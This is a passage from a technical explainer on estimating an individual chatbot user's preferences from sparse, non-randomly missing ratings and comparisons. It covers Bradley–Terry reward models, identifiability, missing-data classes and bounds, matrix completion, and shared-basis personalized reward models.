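# Learning individual values from sparse and non-randomly missing feedback

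## What a few self-chosen ratings can and cannot show

Developers train chatbots partly on human feedback. People rate answers or pick the better of two, and the developers fit a model that predicts those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, normally merges many people's judgements into one standard for everyone. A system meant to serve a particular person's values needs an estimate of what that person prefers. That estimate is hard to make because a single user judges few answers and partly chooses which ones.

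Researchers arrange such feedback in a feedback matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. If an item is a single answer, the cell holds a rating, such as a thumbs up or a number of stars. If an item is a pair of answers to the same prompt (the text the user typed), the cell holds a pairwise comparison, the user's choice of the better answer. Most cells are empty. Researchers can study individual users' rows in public datasets that record who gave each judgement, such as PRISM and Community Alignment. Much of the theory comes from older work on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products.

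### From choices to rewards

A reward function gives every prompt x and answer y a number r(x, y), such that higher numbers predict what a person, or a population, prefers. A reward model is a trained model that estimates this function from feedback. For comparisons, the usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts with a positive strength p for each answer and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

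P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Developers fit a reward model by running a logistic regression on reward differences, adjusting the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences between rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding to r any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A user who loves both answers to a question and a user who finds both useless can make identical choices. And if a model scores a poem at 3 and a recipe at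 1, the user did not necessarily like the poem better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on measuring the strength of preferences, scores are comparable only between items that similar comparisons connect. If a data set compares poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the scores for the two kinds are on separate scales.

A per-user reward function, r_u(x, y), adds a label for the user, so each row of the matrix has its own function. Each user also has their own constants and their own amount of noise. If Anna reads both answers with care and Ben only glances at them, Ben's choices will be closer to 50–50 even if the two value the same things equally, and the Bradley–Terry fit will give him smaller reward gaps. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice (the quantity inside σ) as η + β × Δ, where Δ is the gap the person would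 see after full consideration, β is the attention given to the comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. We cannot separate η, β and Δ from choices alone. A reward function therefore predicts what a person picks but may not fully capture what the person values, especially when the important difference is hard to notice.

A person's choices can also fail to follow the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit then converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The selection of pairs therefore affects the result even with unlimited data. Xing constructs a case with three answers in which the majority picks the better answer in every pair, but the fit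 ranks an inferior answer above the best one because raters notice some differences far more readily than others.

### Too little data, or the wrong data

A quantity is identifiable if the full probability distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces this definition to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that we know this distribution and asking whether the quantity follows from it. If it does, the remaining error is statistical imprecision, which shrinks as observations accumulate. If it does not, more observations of the same kind cannot determine it, and only different data or a further assumption can help.

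Someone learning one person's preferences can run into both problems. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, study an experimenter who offers a subject a series of choices between two options. In one of their examples, the options are numbers between 0 and 1 and the subject always prefers the larger. If the experimenter knew the subject's choices over all pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, and assumed that the preference was continuous, they could infer the whole ranking. Yet after any finite number of choices, there is still a preference that fits all of them and ranks 0 above 1. To solve this, Chambers and colleagues propose requiring the subject's preference to respect an ordering that everybody accepts beforehand, such as "more of every good is better". Answers to open questions have no such ordering. A chatbot has to rely instead on assumptions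 about how rewards vary from one answer to the next, and when a user has given only thirty ratings, what it infers depends heavily on those assumptions.

Identifiability also depends on how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of how people judge short stretches of an artificial agent's behaviour, and defines identifiability in terms of an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences. The common account assumes that people add up the rewards along each stretch. If they do so and choose without any noise, even an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences may not determine an equivalent reward function. Noise helps because how often a person picks A over B carries information about the size of the gap, whereas error-free choices reveal only the order.

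### Two steps that leave a cell empty

A rating enters the matrix only if the user sees the item (exposure) and then decides to give feedback on it (the response decision). The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) separates the distortions that come from each step. Exposure bias arises because users see only some of the items, so a missing interaction need not mean dislike. Selection bias arises because users choose what they rate. The survey reports a comparison between ratings of randomly selected items and ratings of items that users selected themselves. Users tended to rate what they liked, and they were also more likely to rate items they found particularly good or bad. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between exposure and response.

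Whether chatbot users give feedback depends heavily on the kind of conversation. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) look at feedback that people leave in passing, such as copying an answer. They model the recorded feedback as Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, so a copy appears only when both are 1. People often copy a satisfactory factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A missing copy is therefore stronger evidence that the user didn't like the answer in the factual case than in the casual one.

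A cell's propensity is the probability that the user's feedback on that item enters the matrix. It equals the chance that the user sees the item times the chance that they respond after seeing it. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes systems that control which cells are filled, where the propensities are known, from systems in which users select for themselves and the analyst has to estimate the propensities. A chatbot mixes the two. Its developer can log every answer shown, but the user wrote the prompts that led to those answers and chose which answers to rate.

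Ordinary testing does not reveal the damage. Schnabel and colleagues describe an imaginary film service whose horror lovers give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, while its romance lovers do the reverse. Both groups mostly rate films they like, so one-star ratings are scarce, and a clearly worse set of predictions scores higher than a better one on the observed ratings. Held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons set aside from fitting that a model predicts correctly, has the same flaw because the test comparisons were selected in the same way as the rest.

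### Rubin's classes

Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on. The scheme goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, although *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper did not yet use the term "missing completely at random". *A note on the statistical view of matrix completion* (Li, 2016) expresses the classes for a ratings table, where Y is the complete table and M is the pattern of empty cells.

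Data are missing completely at random if P(M | Y) = P(M), meaning that the pattern of missing ratings, M, is independent of the ratings, Y. This would be the case if a chatbot requested a rating after one in eight answers, chosen at random, and the user always gave one.

Ratings are missing at random if the pattern of missing ratings depends only on what the developer has observed. Suppose that the chatbot requests ratings after half of its coding answers and a tenth of all others, that the user always gives one when asked, and that the developer records the topic. Coding answers are over-represented among the rated answers, but within each topic the rated answers are a fair sample. Ratings are also missing at random if a user permanently stops rating after a third recorded thumbs down, because the developer has a record of what caused the gap.

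Data are missing not at random if, even after accounting for everything observed, whether a value is missing still depends on the missing values themselves. The standard case is a user who clicks thumbs-up when an answer delights her and otherwise leaves no rating. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate three kinds of missingness with a school survey of obesity: some pupils accidentally lose the questionnaire, some age groups refuse to report their weight, and some obese pupils don't report theirs because they are obese.

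Whether ratings are missing at random depends on what the developer records. If a user rates only during working hours and is easier to please then, the data may be missing at random when the log includes time stamps, but not when it leaves them out. Adding a variable to the analysis can also create a dependence between the gaps and the missing values that was absent before, as Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. In their study of a Stockholm health survey, adding income pulled the estimated effects towards zero. They also use a stricter definition of missing at random than Rubin's, which concerned only the pattern of gaps that occurred. Theirs covers every pattern that could have occurred, which an analyst needs to show that an estimate approaches the truth as data grow.

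Manski considers the assumption behind the middle class rarely credible for data that a researcher gathers by passive observation, and sees agreement on it only for ideal randomised experiments. Li argues that it suffices for filling in a low-rank table, one in which every row combines a few shared patterns, but concedes that it is still a bit too strong for film ratings. Positivity must also hold, meaning that every cell of interest has a propensity above zero. A user who never rates medical answers violates it for that whole topic. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) states both conditions for comparisons between language models, and warns that the target may not be identifiable without them.

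*A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) notes that the assumption mostly cannot be checked against the data, because the check needs the missing values. Mohan and Pearl still derive tests that some models of missing data can fail, though they also find claims about dependence that no test can check. In the simplest setting, we cannot test whether liking an answer makes a user more likely to rate it, and simple arithmetic shows why.

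### One thousand answers

Suppose a user sees 1,000 answers and rates 125 of them, giving 100 thumbs up and 25 thumbs down. These ratings fit at least two accounts of how many of the 1,000 she liked.

| | She rates what she likes | She rates regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Answers she likes | 500 | 800 |
| Chance that she rates a liked answer | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Chance that she rates a disliked answer | 0.05 | 0.125 |
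| Expected thumbs up | 100 | 100 |
| Expected thumbs down | 25 | 25 |
| Expected unrated answers | 875 | 875 |

The ratings are missing not at random in the left column and completely at random in the right column. The two accounts agree on the totals and also on the probabilities for each answer, which are 10% for a thumb up, 2.5% for a thumb down and 87.5% for silence. Because the observable data have the same distribution under both accounts, the liked share is not identifiable.

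An analyst who treats the 125 ratings as a random sample will estimate that she likes 80% of answers, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That interval excludes 50%, which is the correct figure if the left column is true. With a thousand times as many answers and ratings, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points, and the analyst excludes the correct figure with even more confidence.

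Many other accounts also fit the record. Let L be the share of answers she likes, a the chance that she rates a liked answer, and b the chance that she rates a disliked one. The record gives only two equations for these three unknowns, L × a = 0.10 and (1 − L) × b = 0.025. Any L from 10% to 97.5% therefore fits, with a = 0.10 / L and b = 0.025 / (1 − L). Below 10%, a would exceed 1, and above 97.5%, b would.

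Manski reaches such bounds by splitting the population into its observed and unobserved parts. The liked share equals 0.8 × 0.125 + q × 0.875, where q is the liked share among the unrated answers. Without assumptions about those answers, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the liked share again lies between 10% and 97.5%. This interval is 87.5 points wide, which equals the share of answers without a rating. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) extends the calculation to ratings from 1 to M, where the interval for the mean has width (M − 1) times the missing share. It also shows that the bounds are sharp, meaning no valid method can narrow them without further information. If the same user gave stars out of five and her 125 ratings averaged 4, her mean over all 1,000 answers could lie between 1.375 and 4.875.

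Reporting the midpoint of the interval does not remove the uncertainty from missing ratings. Pollsters face the same problem when people decline to answer, and *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) calculates that the midpoint can be wrong by up to half the non-response share, whatever the sample size. For this user, the midpoint is about 54% and could be wrong by up to about 44 percentage points.

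Both extremes imply odd behavior, since L is 10% only if she rates every answer she likes and 97.5% only if she rates every answer she dislikes. Milder assumptions can rule out one or both. If she is at least as likely to rate an answer she likes as one she dislikes, L cannot exceed 80%. If she is at most four times as likely to rate one kind as the other, L lies between 50% and about 94%. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. For example, someone who uses the thumb mainly to complain breaks the assumption behind the 80% ceiling.

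Extra information about the unrated answers can also help. Chen and colleagues have a language model read each conversation and estimate how satisfied the customer was. The estimate can be poor. They assume only that, among equally satisfied customers, it is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, using these estimates made the intervals about 89% narrower. The assumption could fail if talkative customers both give the language model more signs of satisfaction and are more willing to leave a rating.

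All these figures concern the overall share of liked answers, but a reward function has to predict which answers a person likes, and self-chosen ratings are even less informative about that. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were poems and the user rated none of them, the bounds on the share of poems they like are 0% and 100%. Comparisons have the same problem. If a user chooses only when they prefer the second answer to the first, the second answer wins every recorded comparison.

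### What one might want to learn

The data may identify one quantity but not another, so it matters which one a researcher wants to estimate. Researchers in this field estimate three quantities: one person's reward function, the distribution of reward functions in a population, and the population average.

Suppose half of all users always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones. On average the population is indifferent to length, but the distribution of preferences has two equal camps, and Anna's reward function depends on which camp she is in. A single comparison from each of many randomly selected people identifies the average choice, a 50–50 split, but the same split would appear if everybody flipped a coin. Two comparisons from each person tell these cases apart, because members of a camp give the same answer twice and coin-flippers do so only half the time. Neither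 result shows which camp Anna is in, and finding that out requires feedback from her.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives each annotator a separate reward function and examines what a single Bradley–Terry model learns from their combined comparisons. If developers then optimise for the learned reward without constraint, the system chooses the Borda winner, the answer with the best average record against the alternatives. That answer may not even have the highest average reward, because a slight preference and a strong one can count almost equally in a head-to-head vote.

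Researchers have dealt with the shortage of individual data in four ways, which the user with 125 ratings can illustrate. Some pool users. They assume that her row resembles a mixture of a few shared patterns, and fill its gaps using ratings from other people. Some weight each rating by dividing it by its propensity, the chance that she would give it. With a propensity of 0.2, her 100 thumbs up stand for 500 liked answers, provided that the 0.2 is right. Others design how the ratings are collected, and would ask her about a random selection of the 875 answers she didn't rate. The rest don't try to estimate her row, and instead use her ratings, along with everyone else's, to learn how preferences vary across the population.

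## The case for pooling users: completing a sparse matrix

The user with 125 ratings left 875 answers unrated. If tastes vary in only a few ways, other people's ratings can fill those gaps, and she needs to give only a handful of ratings instead of a thousand. Mathematicians call the problem of filling in the missing ratings matrix completion. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) uses Netflix film ratings to motivate the problem, citing a common belief that only a few factors contribute to a person's tastes.

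### Counting the unknowns

Suppose that every user's row is a mixture of r shared patterns. (In this section r is the rank, meaning the number of patterns, and not a reward.) With two patterns, say brevity and warmth, each answer has a score on both, each user has a weight on both, and

rating = weight on brevity × brevity score + weight on warmth × warmth score.

Describing n users and m items this way takes nr weights and mr scores. Some of these numbers are redundant. If we double every brevity score and halve every brevity weight, all the ratings stay the same. More generally, we can replace the r patterns with any r independent mixtures of them and adjust the weights to compensate. Choosing the mixtures takes r² numbers, so the table has r(n + m) − r² = r(n + m − r) free numbers. Shapiro, Xie and Zhang (2020) give the same count for tables of rank r in *On characteristic rank for matrix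 and tensor completion*.

With 10,000 users, 1,000 answers and five patterns, this comes to 54,975 free numbers, or about 5.5 per user, in a table of ten million cells. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, note that if we see fewer cells than there are free numbers, infinitely many tables of the same rank can match the data, whichever cells we see.

If other people's ratings have revealed the patterns, a user's only unknowns are her r weights, and each of her ratings gives one linear equation in them. Ratings of r sufficiently different answers determine her whole row. Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2014) point out in *Deterministic Conditions for Subspace Identifiability from Incomplete Sampling* that fewer than r ratings are not enough in general. Suppose the patterns are brevity and warmth, and her only rating is a 5 for an answer that scores 1 on both. Her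 weights then add up to 5, but they could be 5 and 0 or 0 and 5, so her rating of an answer that scores 1 on brevity and 0 on warmth could be 5 or 0.

Real ratings are noisy, so in practice she needs to give more than r of them. If the patterns are known and she rates k random answers, with k much larger than r, the noise adds roughly r/k times its variance to the average squared error of her predicted ratings. With five patterns and 125 ratings, that is about 4% of the noise variance. Pooling is attractive because the number of ratings she must give depends on the number of patterns and hardly at all on the number of answers.

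### When the gaps are random

However many entries a table has in total, every row and column needs at least one for the table to be completed. In a table of rank one, for example, each rating is a user's weight times an item's score, so no method can recover the weight of a user who has rated nothing or the score of an item that nobody has rated.

Random sampling can leave rows empty long after the number of observed cells reaches the number of free parameters. A rank-one table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has 1,999 free parameters. If we observe 2,000 random cells, the average row has two entries, but about 135 rows have none. The expected number of empty rows doesn't fall below one until the average row has about seven entries, roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000. This is why all the guarantees include a factor of log n.

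The patterns must also be spread over many users and items. Candès and Recht give the example of a table that contains a single 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. It has rank one, but someone who looks at a random 90% of its cells will see nothing but zeros one time in ten. They measure concentration with a quantity called coherence. For the r-dimensional space U that the patterns span across the n users,

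μ(U) = (n/r) × the largest value of ‖P_U e_i‖² over users i,

where e_i is the vector with a 1 for user i and 0 for everyone else, and P_U projects it onto U. The coherence is 1 if the patterns involve all users equally, and n/r if one of the patterns belongs to a single user. A table is incoherent if this number is small for both users and items. The condition matters a great deal for individual values. Nobody else's ratings can reveal a taste that only one person has, so pooling works best for people whose tastes are unusual mixtures of common ones.

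Searching directly for the lowest-rank table that fits the data takes too much computation for all but tiny tables. Candès and Recht instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strong each pattern is. They prove that this recovers the true table exactly, with high probability, if the observed cells are a uniform random sample, the table is incoherent, and enough entries are observed. Later work lowered the number of entries required. Panish and Villani (2025), in *Matrix Completion*, summarise the classical guarantee as μrn log² n entries, and Ding and Chen (2018), in *Leave-one-out Approach for Matrix Completion*, reduce the logarithmic dependence on n to a single factor of log n. The last column of the table below gives the number of entries per row for a million users, a million items, five patterns and μ = 1, with every unspecified constant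 set to 1.

| Result | Entries for an n × n table, up to a constant | Entries per row |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht, sufficient | μ r n^(6/5) log n | about 1,100 |
| Candès and Tao, sufficient | μ² r n log⁶ n | about 35 million |
| Panish and Villani's summary, sufficient | μ r n log² n | about 950 |
| Ding and Chen, sufficient | μ r log(μr) n log n | about 110 |
| Candès and Tao, necessary | μ r n log n | about 70 |

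The second row requires more entries than the table has. It improves on the first only when n is astronomically large, because only then is log⁶ n smaller than n^(1/5). (Candès and Tao also use a stricter form of incoherence.) These theorems show how the requirement grows, but a developer cannot use them to decide how many ratings to collect. They can also greatly overstate the number of entries needed. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues describe a table of 1,000 by 2,000 cells with rank 30, for which the best guarantee they knew of required every entry. In simulations, a standard algorithm completed such tables from fewer than half the entries, using only half the columns.

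The necessary number of ratings comes from a worst case in which the users form r groups and each group cares only about its own share of the items. A rating outside that share is always zero and gives no information, so each user needs at least one rating inside it. This takes r times as many random ratings as before.

There is some evidence that a few patterns can describe people's real tastes. Panish and Villani fitted film ratings from the MovieLens service and predicted held-out ratings best with a fairly small rank. They also report that models of the Netflix data typically need only 5 to 20 factors. But users also chose which films to rate in the held-out data, so this supports low rank only for the kinds of films people choose to rate.

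### Thumbs and comparisons

A thumb up or down contains less information than a numerical rating. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies tables in which each visible cell holds a yes or a no. The chance of a yes is f(z), where z is the cell's underlying value and f is a known function such as the logistic function σ.

Without noise, a thumbs up would mean only that z is positive. Even if we saw every cell of a rank-one table, we could change the sizes of all the weights and scores without changing any rating, as long as their signs stayed the same. As with comparisons, noise makes the problem solvable. Suppose that 100 answers all score 1 on the only pattern and that a user's weight on it is either 0.5 or 3. If she never makes a mistake, she gives 100 thumbs up either way. With logistic noise, she gives about 62 in the first case and 95 in the second. She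 judges each answer only once, but low rank means that the same weight applies to all of them, so the share of thumbs up reveals the size of that weight, though only relative to the noise.

For a d × d table of rank r, Davenport and colleagues show that a number of thumbs proportional to rd can be enough, and that in some cases the result is as accurate as one based on the exact values. The values must be bounded, because a user who would approve of an answer 99.97% of the time is nearly impossible to tell from one who would approve 99.99% of the time. In a test on film ratings from 1 to 5, their method did significantly better than a standard completion method, even though theirs used only one bit per rating and the standard method used the full ratings.

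The same approach works for pairwise comparisons. In *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Lu and Negahban (2014) give every user a hidden score for every item, assume that the table of scores has low rank, and apply the Bradley–Terry model to each user separately. Comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant, so they require each user's scores to sum to zero. Chatbot users compare only answers to the same prompt, so the matching convention would make each user's scores sum to zero within each prompt.

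They then choose the table that makes the observed comparisons likely while keeping its nuclear norm small. Lu and Negahban prove that this does not take many more comparisons than ratings, even though 20 ratings can be turned into 190 comparisons. If n is the number of random comparisons and d is the average of the numbers of users and items, the squared error is at most of order rd log d / n, which matches the results for ordinary ratings. In their simulations, with rank 4 and up to 250 users and items, the error fell at this rate. Park, Neeman and colleagues addressed the same problem on a larger scale in *Preference completion* (2015).

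All of these results assume that we see a random sample of the cells or pairs. *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (2015), a related paper, lists more general sampling as an open problem.

### Raters with nothing in common

In real data, people rate what they come across and care about, which can leave groups of users with no rated items in common. Suppose user A gives items 1 and 2 ratings of 2 and 4, user B gives items 3 and 4 ratings of 3 and 6, and the full table of ratings has rank one. Here are two ways to complete it.

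| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's actual ratings | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| B's actual ratings | – | – | 3 | 6 |
| A, if both have the same weight | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| B, if both have the same weight | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| A, if A has twice B's weight | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| B, if A has twice B's weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Both completions have rank one and fit all four ratings perfectly, so A's rating of item 3 could be 3 or 6. It could be any number except zero, because nothing in the data links A's scale to B's. If B also rated item 1, only one completion would fit. It would be the first if B's rating were 2 and the second if it were 1.

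More users of the same kinds would not help. If two users rate items 1 and 2, and two others rate items 3 and 4, we have eight ratings for a rank-one table with seven free numbers. But two of the ratings repeat information already in the others, and no rating connects the two halves of the table, so the ratio between them remains unknown.

A completion can therefore fit the observed ratings perfectly and still be wrong. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues give a similar example and propose a check for data without noise. They complete the table using some of the users, then test whether the resulting patterns also fit a separate set of users exactly. If the second set's ratings are well enough connected, only the correct patterns will fit them.

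### Which cells are enough

Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues also work out what "well enough connected" means for any rank. Take sets of r + 1 items that some user has rated together. To determine the patterns, we need m − r such sets, chosen so that any k of them include at least k + r different items between them. If no such choice exists, the table has no unique completion. If one exists, at least r users have rated each of the chosen sets, and every user has at least r ratings, then the completion is unique for almost every table of rank r. ("Almost every" leaves out special tables that a random draw would hit with probability zero.)

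For rank one, the sets are pairs of items, and the condition requires the pairs to link all the items together. In one of the paper's examples, users link items 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3, and 4 and 5. The first three pairs cover three items instead of the required four, so one of them is redundant, and items 4 and 5 are cut off from the rest. Replacing the link between 1 and 3 with one between 3 and 4 connects all five items.

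Checking the condition on a large table can take too long, but random patterns usually satisfy it. If r is at most a sixth of m, the condition holds with probability 1 − ε when m − r users each rate at least 9 log(m/ε) + 12 random items, or 2r if that is more. With 1,000 items and a probability of 99%, this is about 116 ratings each.

Shapiro and colleagues offer a test that is easier to compute. It calculates the rank of a matrix of derivatives to show whether a completion is unique among nearby tables, though a different completion could still exist further away.

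*Matrix Completion with Deterministic Sampling* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition that is easier to apply to a single user. The items each user has rated must vary in all r ways that items in the whole table do, and the people who rated each item must vary in all r ways too. If either part fails, infinitely many tables of the same or lower rank fit the data. Suppose a user has rated thirty coding answers that vary in brevity but not in warmth. She has far more than two ratings, but they contain no information about her weight on warmth. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A 2 × 2 table of rank one can satisfy it when we see only the two cells on the diagonal, yet the other two cells could be any numbers whose product equals that of the diagonal cells.

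### When the reason for a gap matters

None of these conditions depends on why a cell is empty. If the table has exactly rank r and the ratings contain no noise, each rating gives the true value of one cell, whether the user rated the item by chance or because she loved it. Which rank-r tables fit the ratings depends only on which cells we see and what they contain. If only one table fits, it is the true table.

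The result holds for almost every table however users choose what to rate, even if they select by taste and the table itself determines the pattern of gaps. A finite table has finitely many possible patterns of gaps, and each has an exceptional set of tables with probability zero. Together, these sets still have probability zero. The random-sampling theorems, by contrast, depend on chance to produce a good pattern. If horror lovers rate only horror and romance lovers only romance, their choices produce a disconnected pattern, and the disconnection prevents recovery.

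Completion can even recover cells that we could never have seen. *Symmetric Matrix Completion with ReLU Sampling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies tables in which every negative entry is missing. Those cells have zero propensity, which violates positivity. Under mild assumptions, the best low-rank fit is still exactly right without noise and approximately right with it. The result covers symmetric tables, such as those of similarities, in which items that resemble each other form fully visible blocks, but not tables of users and items. The best fit was also harder to find than with random gaps. The usual algorithm generally got stuck when started at random, so the authors had to design a better starting point.

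When ratings are noisy, the reason a rating is missing can matter even if the pattern of observed entries is good. Suppose a user's true value for an answer is 3, but she experiences it as a 2 or a 4 with equal probability, depending on her mood. If she rates the answer only when she experiences it as a 4, every recorded rating is too high by 1, and collecting more ratings will not correct the error.

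The error also varies across answers. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution and she records only positive experiences, answers with true values of −1, 0, 1 and 2 have average recorded ratings of about 0.5, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.1. The gap between the worst and the best shrinks from 3 to about 1.5. A low-rank method that fits the recorded ratings will reproduce these wrong values.

Selection does this damage only when it depends on the noise. A user who asks for horror stories because she knows she likes them is choosing by her settled taste, and the noise comes later, when she reads them. If she then rates all of them, her ratings are right on average, even though the data are missing not at random. Users' choices about what to see often depend on settled taste in this way. The decision whether to rate an answer is more likely to cause the damage, because the user makes it after experiencing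 the answer, when it can depend on the noise.

With thumbs, the resulting error can go unnoticed. As before, let a and b be the chances that a user rates an answer she likes and one she doesn't. If she likes an answer with probability σ(z), then the share of thumbs up among her recorded ratings of such answers is σ(z + log(a/b)). In the earlier example of the user who rates what she likes, a was 0.2 and b was 0.05, so every value shifts up by log 4, or about 1.4, and an answer she has a 50% chance of liking appears to have an 80% chance. Adding the same amount to a whole row raises the rank of the table by at most one, so a low-rank model can fit the shifted values perfectly. This shift doesn't change how her answers are ranked. But if she uses thumbs mainly to complain when the topic is code and to praise when it is poems, the shift differs between topics, and the model will rank poems too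 high and code too low.

### Why data missing at random are safe

Li shows that fitting a low-rank table by least squares amounts to maximum likelihood estimation when the noise is normal with equal variance. In other words, the fit is the table Z that makes the observed ratings most probable. Strictly, we should also account for the probability of the pattern of gaps, M. When the ratings are missing at random, the full likelihood splits into two factors:

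P(observed ratings, M | Z) = P(M | observed ratings) × P(observed ratings | Z).

The first factor does not contain Z, so we can ignore it when we search for the best table, provided that the parameters that determine which ratings are missing are not tied to Z. When the ratings are missing not at random, M also depends on the missing values, which depend on Z, so the factorization no longer holds.

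This covers cases that the random-sampling theorems exclude. A chatbot might use a person's past ratings to decide which answers to show next. If the person rates everything shown, the pattern of missing ratings is far from uniform, but it depends only on recorded ratings, so an ordinary fit is still valid. In Li's simulations with 300 × 300 tables, the errors were nearly the same whether the entries were missing at random or completely at random. At rank 20, the largest errors were 1.395% and 1.402%. Li gave both kinds of data the same number of gaps in similar positions, so the comparison separates the effect of what caused the gaps from the effect of where they fell. However, a valid fit can still leave missing ratings undetermined. If a coin toss had decided that A and B would rate different items, their ratings would be missing completely at random, but the likelihood would still be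 the same for both completions.

### When a whole block is missing

Some users never rate a whole category of answers. Suppose one group rates both code and poems, while a second group rates only code. The table then has three filled blocks and one empty block, the second group's ratings of poems. We can predict these ratings for Ben, who is in the second group, by finding a mixture of first-group users that reproduces his ratings of code and applying the same mixture to their ratings of poems. In the rank-one case, where users' ratings are proportional to each other, if Anna gives a piece of code 2 and a poem 4, and Ben gives the code 1, his predicted rating for the poem is 2. Ben has rated no poems, so only the low-rank assumption justifies this prediction.

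Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, explain that this works only if every pattern that affects the missing block also appears in the block where the first group rates code. If a taste for metaphor affects ratings of poems but not of code, two mixtures can both match all of Ben's ratings but predict different ratings for the poems.

Earlier results on gaps of this kind required the table to have exactly low rank, or its patterns to drop sharply in strength after the first few. In real data, the strength usually declines gradually. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that recovery is still possible if the strength of the i-th pattern, measured as a variance, falls at least as fast as 1/i^(1+γ). Fitting the model once gives a guarantee if γ is above 3 and the fit meets a stability condition. A two-stage procedure works for any γ above zero.

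Capponi and Stojnic (2024), in *Exact Error in Matrix Completion*, calculate how well nuclear-norm minimisation fills a single missing block in large tables. They find a sharp boundary between cases where the error is guaranteed to stay finite and cases where it is not. For a block taking up a fixed share of the table, the number of patterns the method can handle grows in proportion to the table's size. Simulations agreed closely with the theory even for tables of only a few dozen rows.

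These guarantees assume that people who rate poems and people who avoid them share the same patterns of preference. Someone may avoid poems because of a dislike that doesn't show up in their other ratings, in which case other people's ratings of poems would poorly predict theirs. Only ratings of poems from people who normally avoid them could test this assumption.

Chatbots also create gaps that matrix completion cannot fill. A film collects ratings for years, but a chatbot writes a new answer to almost every prompt. Nobody has rated that answer, so its column is empty, and ratings of other answers don't determine its scores unless the model can predict them from the text.

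## The case for pooling users: reward models with a shared basis

Reward models with a shared basis can score an answer that nobody has rated, because they compute scores from the answer's text. Once a model has learned from other users to score text on, say, brevity and warmth, it needs only a few comparisons from a new user to estimate how much she cares about each.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) derive the approach from the low-rank tables of comparisons that Lu and Negahban studied. They point out that such a table cannot hold everything a language model might write, because each text would need its own column. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for 2,048 of them can handle more than 10^9,000 different texts.

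### From text to a personal score

In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, user u's reward for answer y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · w_u.

The embedding e(x, y) is a list of d numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the prompt and the answer. Developers freeze this model (leave it unchanged), so the same prompt and answer have the same embedding for every user. The shared basis V is a table with d rows and K columns. Multiplying the embedding by V turns the d numbers into K scores, such as one for brevity and one for warmth. The user weights w_u are K numbers that measure how much each score matters to user u. Only these weights differ between users. K corresponds to the rank in matrix completion.

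Suppose a terse answer scores 2 points higher than a friendly one on brevity and 2 points lower on warmth. Anna's weights are 1 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, so her reward for the terse answer is higher by 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks it 73% of the time. Ben's weights are 0.5 and 1.5, so his reward for the terse answer is lower by 2, and he picks it 12% of the time.

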